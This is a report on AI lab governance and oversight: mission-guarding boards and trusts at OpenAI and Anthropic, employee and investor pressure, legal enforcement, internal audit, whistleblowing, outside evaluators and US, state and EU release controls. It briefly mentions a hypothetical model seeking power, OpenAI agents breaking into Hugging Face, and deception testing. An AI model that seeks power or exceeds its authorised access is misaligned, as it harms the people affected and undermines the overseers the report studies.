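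The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board, on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

For about twenty years, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever agreed to keep it open. If so, the board did what its supporters had hoped.

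The arrangement broke down over sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. The board wanted the company's Israeli licensee to stop selling ice cream there. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board decided to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and sent its own statement to NBC.

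Several US states sold their Unilever investments, customers organized boycotts, and the board and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the disputed territory, so the directors' attempt to stop those sales ended up making them harder to stop. Unilever got rid of its whole ice cream business in 2025.

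Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies.

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, giving in to founders, investors and staff, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Nobody can measure how well a guardian serves humanity, so a company can't reward good decisions, and investors can't replace a guardian who makes bad ones. A stubborn or mistaken guardian can therefore cause a lot of damage before anyone can intervene.

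This is a real danger for AI labs, whose missions are even vaguer than Ben & Jerry's. Guardians told to benefit humanity could find a reason to intervene in almost anything. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision had nothing to do with Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. But a dispute over delaying an unsafe model would be much closer to the reason labs created their guardians.

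But these are only two cases, and both allow the explanation that the guardians lost because they had too little practical power, and might have achieved their aims with more. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a decision but did not control the people who had to carry it out. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop the staff from leaving with him. It is also uncertain whether the 2023 crisis made OpenAI less safe, and Fried and Reiter say only that it "may well" have. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

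Their argument also implies that if only one or two labs have guardians, other labs will rush to take any profitable opportunity the guardians turn down. The public then benefits little, even when the guardians choose well. This agrees with the race models, in which one careful team does little good unless it replaces a careless one.

### What remains of the investor "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, a power they called a kill switch. They expected the kill switch to discourage the trustees from doing too much, although it also made them more likely to do too little.

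People who wanted a strong trust had worried about the kill switch. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The full details were still secret when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, but Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus that October.

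Anthropic's trustees are not fully protected, because people with a financial interest in the company can overrule them. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can do so together. A trustee considering a confrontation has to take this into account.

Outside investors can no longer dismiss the trust without the founders' votes, because everyone except the founders now has only 49.9 percent of the general vote, short of even a simple majority. An investor who bought shares in November 2026 should not count on being able to dismiss a trust that is too cautious. The trustees have more reason to worry about the founders, and less about Wall Street, than Fried and Reiter thought.

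Whether this is good for safety depends on the founders, each of whom has pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge reduces their personal interest in a high share price, but perhaps not by much, since a fall in the shares also leaves them less to give to causes they want to fund. The trust is supposed to protect the mission from people who might abandon it, but it offers the least protection against the founders, who have the most influence over the company.

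### Employees as a force for profit

The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that both labs guarded against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon their social commitments.

Suppose a company avoids polluting and its shares are worth $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. Many shareholders might give up $10 to prevent the pollution, but each owns so few shares that refusing the offer would almost never change the result. They therefore don't feel responsible for the pollution, and they sell. The company's directors can anticipate this, so they may start polluting themselves to raise the share price and keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

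The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But the Harvard chapter points out that employees paid partly in shares, and technology companies that supply money and computing power, also profit when an AI company grows. It calls them "superstakeholders." They don't need votes to influence a lab that can't easily replace them. The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023.

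Anthropic's listing shows how large these interests have become. NPR estimated that 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of stock, or an average of roughly $44 million each. If a delay caused the shares to fall by 10 percent, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Early employees probably own far more than recent ones.

Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through their funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has capped Amazon's stake at 12 percent and mostly gives its partners shares without votes. These limits stop a partner from taking over the board, but the ability to withhold $30 billion still gives Google considerable influence.

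The Harvard chapter explains OpenAI's 2023 crisis well, but it may underestimate employees who care about the mission. Important Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, two months before a listing that would make many of them rich. Someone with $44 million can also afford to lose a tenth of it. Staff who have already sold some shares may be freer to speak than those still waiting for their first chance to sell.

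Anthropic has also given its employees formal power. The prospectus creates Class E shares for staff other than the founders, which carry votes on a few specified matters. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, Anthropic's staff formally hold an influence that OpenAI's staff could exert only by threatening to quit. These votes could protect the trust as long as employees believe in it, because the founders would need employees' help to overrule it. The votes will protect it less if new employees care more about the share price, as the research on hiring at the Bolivian lenders suggests they might.

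### Who can enforce the mission

A trust or foundation that guards a company's mission is most useful if someone can sue when the company ignores that mission. Both labs are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which gives outsiders very little power to enforce the mission.

People affected by a company's conduct, its customers, and safety groups acting for the public cannot sue it for neglecting its public benefit. They can sue only over their own injuries, as they could with any company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and gives this as a reason for creating the trust.

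Under Delaware law, stockholders in a listed company can sue if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Large funds could easily qualify, and so could many employees, since the average employee holds about 22 times the minimum. But courts generally let a decision stand if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve.

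Most of the people who can enforce the mission would lose money if they succeeded. If a fund won a lawsuit forcing Anthropic to delay a model, the fund's own shares might fall in value. Some investors would sue anyway, especially if they expected an accident to cost them more than a delay, but relying on them would be unwise.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how being a public benefit corporation can protect a company's directors. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for an important public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interest. Little is known about how well this works under pressure, because the listed public benefit corporations before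 Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, were all much smaller.

Enforcing the trust agreement is harder still. Sharma explains that investors must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year before they can sue, and must stay above that level throughout the case. The founders' special share does not count towards the total. Nobody who first bought at the listing can qualify before November 2027, and a tenth of the voting shares would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. If the founders and management were ignoring it, the trustees would probably have to sue on their own.

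OpenAI has a clear advantage here because it began as a charity. The two attorneys general can sue without owning shares or risking their own money. No attorney general has a comparable role at Anthropic, which has always been a business. But the two officials have many other duties, and few of their lawyers are likely to know whether a new model needs more testing, so they are better placed to stop a change of ownership than a launch.

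Public companies also have to disclose more than private ones, and Gadinis thinks these disclosures, and investors' questions about them, could matter as much as Anthropic's formal safeguards. This is plausible for financial pressures such as revenue targets. Disclosure is less likely to help with safety tests, because investors mostly ask about safety when they think it will affect profits.

### A three-month delay

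Suppose each lab has a new model ready and customers are waiting for it. The safety body thinks the model needs three more months of testing. The chief executive disagrees, and most of the staff want to launch.

A delay of this length would be expensive but affordable for Anthropic. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the quarter before, according to Mowshowitz. If revenue would otherwise have grown another 45 percent the next quarter, and the delay stopped all of that growth, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that it has also committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, and those bills would continue during the delay.

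A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's employees about $23 billion on paper, three times what the company would lose in sales. But the shares might not fall. They rose in early trading after the company announced a six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, although the chief executive supported that delay.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could order the company to wait. Management could not appeal to investors, and the company's directors would have to leave profit out of their decision. Asking the attorneys general to change the rules would probably take longer than the delay.

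Management's best chance would be to persuade the foundation's board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board. Those directors could press the committee to accept a shorter delay or a limited release. Staff could also threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. But a three-month wait is a much weaker reason to resign than the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive, and anyone who left might lose unvested shares.

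If the committee insisted on a delay, the delay would therefore probably go ahead. The greater risk at OpenAI is that the committee never asks for one. Its members depend on the company for most of what they know about a model, and they remember that most of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 lost their board seats.

At Anthropic, the trust could refuse its approval if management's case relied heavily on the risks from competitors' models. Otherwise it could not order a delay, and the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they had appointed, who are not obliged to follow their wishes. The board could impose the delay by four votes to three if all four supported it, but the model would launch if one of them sided with management.

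The trustees could then replace the three directors they control, but this would not help if those three had already voted for the delay. They could not remove the fourth without the consent of the founders' committee. Gadinis similarly argues that removing directors would take effort and that the trustees might still be unable to remove a majority. Finding new directors could easily take several weeks, and management could launch the model in the meantime.

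Even a victory on the board might not last. The founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and in this example most of the staff already want to launch. Overruling it publicly would embarrass a company that sells itself on safety, so the founders might accept three months' delay to avoid that. But they would be deciding based on Anthropic's reputation, and the trustees could influence that decision but not control it.

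The outcome at Anthropic therefore depends mainly on the founders. If they disagreed among themselves, their votes would generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, who might care even more about the next quarter's results. If they supported the delay, they would hardly need the trust, except to help them resist pressure from investors. The trust would matter most if the founders were unsure, because a formal objection from five people with no money at stake could change their minds.

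Anthropic could make the trust much stronger without giving it control of the company. It could, for example, let the trustees pause each new model once, for up to 90 days, and require anyone who overrode them to explain why in writing. Sharma recommends that boards decide in advance who can impose a pause and who can override it, and that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before a launch is approved. He also suggests checking how the delay would affect pay. At a lab where employees own so much stock, this would show the board how much opposition to expect.

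## Outside testing, law and internal checks

A foundation or trust can block a dangerous launch only if it learns of the danger, and at both labs it depends on management for most of what it knows. Other safeguards have people who don't build the models judge their safety, from auditors paid by the company to government bodies with no product of their own. Those further from the company are more independent but usually know less. The US government is the only outsider publicly known to have delayed a frontier release, and it did so without a law written for that purpose.

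### Auditors who report to the board

Most listed companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's risk management works. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board instead of the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for AI labs. A chief risk officer would tell the directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment.

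Internal audit mainly addresses biased judgement. Schuett notes that the people who test a model during training often also develop it, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Auditors could challenge those interpretations, interview staff and look for dangers that nobody had tested for. They could also check whether safety work gets the resources the company promised. For example, OpenAI's board could have had an auditor find out how much computing power the Superalignment team had received. Internal audit cannot address racing between companies, because rivals would carry on as before.

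In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss what an internal audit team would examine. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Reviews of who can approve or override a launch are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart, so three launches could pass between yearly audits. They therefore recommend a different schedule for each kind of audit. They also see advantages in having a chief auditor on the lab's staff who brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see.

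Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. A board that wants to launch a model can also ignore what its auditors report. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission had a separate director of regulation from 1961, but its leaders could overrule him. A lab could reduce the risk by also sending audit reports to the body that guards its mission. At Anthropic, for example, this would give the trustees information that management didn't write.

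In 2024 Schuett could not find a frontier AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit team, so there is little evidence from AI labs on how well internal audit works. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. In a May 2026 commentary for Fortune, Stavros Gadinis was still urging labs to audit their own compliance and report to an independent board committee.

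### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often notice a problem long before an auditor arrives. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the company's internal auditors, who could take the matter to the board, and would not have to send secrets outside the company. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of sending secrets outside the company in 2026.

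Staff can use a protected reporting channel to expose both neglected safety work and biased decisions, because they see budgets as well as test results. They may also know that their lab is rushing to beat a competitor, but reporting this won't slow the competitor down.

The clearest case of a disclosure changing a company's decision came through the press rather than an internal channel. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares after journalists reported it in May 2024. Internal complaints may have changed decisions too, but they are confidential, so outsiders would rarely hear of a launch that one had delayed.

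Managers can weaken a reporting channel without breaking any rule, such as by not promoting people who use it. An employee who thinks the tests were rushed but can't show that the model is dangerous may also not know whether the protection applies.

### Who pays evaluators, lets them in and decides what they publish

Outside evaluators are more independent than auditors, but labs usually choose them and set the terms. Gomez and colleagues describe evaluations that developers commission on narrow technical questions, such as Apollo Research's tests for deception and Irregular's tests of hacking ability. They found little evidence that outsiders check a lab's governance or its compliance with its own safety policy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that, because labs reveal so little, the checking falls to the labs themselves or to evaluators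 they have hired.

An evaluator that depends on fees from labs has a reason not to upset them. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still needs access to models and staff, and a lab could end METR's work there by withdrawing that access. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the initial plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited METR back twice because the first data were inadequate. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but each time it decided whether the investigation into its own agents could continue.

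Labs can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. A lab and an evaluator could agree beforehand that a neutral third party will settle disputes over redactions, so that the lab cannot use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

Like internal audit, outside evaluation mostly counters biased judgement, and evaluators can detect neglected safety work only if they can see budgets and computing records. Outside evaluation could do more than internal audit to limit racing, because an evaluator with access to several labs could help them keep to an agreed slowdown by confirming that each was complying.

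No outside evaluator is publicly known to have stopped a launch. METR's study may have prompted Anthropic to tell investors that it had reached its threshold for faster AI research, but the company had the same data and might have told them anyway.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them.

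| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public safety framework, plus a public report on each new model | Public safety framework | Safety framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
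| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risks; large labs need an anonymous channel | No section of its own; general state labour law applies | Code rules out retaliation; EU whistleblower law applies |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

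California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But each company decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause rule in February 2026, and it did not prevent that change.

New York came closer to giving someone the power to stop a release. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the act more like California's.

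The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Office can test models itself, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses to withdraw one. However, a company doesn't need approval before it releases a model, so the Commission would usually act after the launch. The EU can also impose much larger fines. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

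The code also supports Schuett's proposal. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the largest risks, and must report the results to the board. The code does not specify who does the checking, so a company could meet this requirement with a weak team.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems (specific products or set-ups) but not for the underlying models. It is therefore unclear which incidents model makers have to report under the Act, although the code gives its signatories more guidance.

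Whistleblower protection has gaps. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the problem. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so it probably wouldn't protect someone whose employer objected to what they told METR. The reports must also concern violations of SB 53 itself or specific, substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. Members of the Superalignment team would have struggled to show that a shortage of chips was such a danger.

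The three sets of rules make biased judgements somewhat easier to spot, but they don't set how much a lab must spend on safety. They help a little with racing because they apply to all large developers, so a lab doesn't fall behind by complying, but none limits how fast a lab can build. The two states also rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Nobody has publicly shown that SB 53 or the EU rules delayed a launch.

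The federal government may weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, as Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) explains. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some of those laws.

Courts could set a higher standard than any of these laws. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owners negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but a radio cost far less than the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a lab that skipped a cheap and sensible safety test could be liable even if its competitors skipped it too. But courts act only after someone has been harmed, and the damage from a catastrophe could be more than any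 company could pay.

### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a voluntary system for testing AI models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

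The government soon put pressure on developers anyway. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. The press reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI confirmed that the government had asked for the limited launch.

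These two cases are the best evidence that an outsider can change a lab's release decision. They are weaker evidence that the framework works, because the Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic and both cases came before officials had finished the framework. Officials completed it in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who could read it.

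Secrecy makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the export controls could have reflected a real danger, a grudge or both. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can't sue under it.

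The framework could reduce bias by having someone other than the builders assess a model. It could also ease the race between American labs, since the government can delay releases from all of them. But the NSA's test covers hacking, and a model could be poor at hacking and still dangerous in other ways. The 30-day wait also applies to release, not development, so a lab could spend that time using the new model to build the next one.

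### Do government testers have a dual mandate?

A Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models has a role in the framework. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new version "pro-innovation". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

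In 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and to support research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Its tasks since 2025 have included helping industry write voluntary standards and testing models for risks to national security, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. One of NIST's own goals is to make sure that the United States leads the world in AI innovation.

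The centre therefore has a dual mandate, though a milder one than the Atomic Energy Commission's. It can't license models, and it doesn't pay anyone to build them. But it supports the companies whose products it tests, and Carrigan linked that combination to poor performance in other agencies. Its access to labs also depends on voluntary agreements, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them. After the 2025 change, it renegotiated its existing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

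People disagree about how much the new aims changed the centre's work. Carvao (2025) sees a shift from reducing long-term risks to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie instead describes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views are partly right, since the centre kept testing models but its leaders had new priorities.

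The US AI safety centre's lack of money and stable leadership may matter more than its aims. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so labs are not necessarily responsible for any of this.

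Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News they feared officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring it more influence and money. The move does not end the dual mandate, because the White House also wants American companies to build AI quickly. The June order begins with a promise not to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation.

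The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It protects government networks but also spies on foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency therefore has little reason to oppose building such models, though it may still judge them well and may be the best qualified agency for this test.

While the centre publishes nothing and the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether its tests have changed a release.

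### Safety bodies that build nothing

Full structural separation would leave safety researchers in the labs but give the final decision on a model's safety to an organization that doesn't build AI or promote the industry, and that can delay any lab's launches. This organization could address both racing between labs and bias. It couldn't make labs spend more on safety research, but they would have a reason to if poor safety work delayed their launches.

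The body would need money that labs and politicians can't easily withhold. CAISSI's yearly budget is less than a quarter of the value of the stock that the average Anthropic employee held after the listing. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing, $10 million would pay for 20 people to test every frontier model in the country. A 0.1 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $67 million a year.

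Expertise would still be scarce. A testing body that builds no models would have to recruit people from labs, and their knowledge would be out of date within a few years. Examiners who hope to return to a lab would have a reason to be lenient, but a ban on returning would put off many of the best candidates. Some research would also require retraining a frontier model, so the body would need legal access to the labs' models and a large supply of chips.

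Kierans and colleagues suggest an incentive for labs to open their records voluntarily. It is based on US nuclear law, which limits how much reactor owners have to pay after an accident. A federal body would certify labs that document their safety decisions properly, and certified labs would get a similar limit. But the limit would leave the public to bear more of the damage from a catastrophe, and certification can become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

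Deciding when the body should step in is also difficult. Kierans and colleagues warn that labs may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, to speed up research, without regulators knowing. A body that examined only finished products could miss the most dangerous stage, so it would also have to follow training and internal use. It would then need to keep examiners inside each lab almost permanently, and they might gradually come to share the builders' view of what is safe. Moving them between labs every year or two would help, but with each move the body would lose some of its detailed knowledge of the lab they left.
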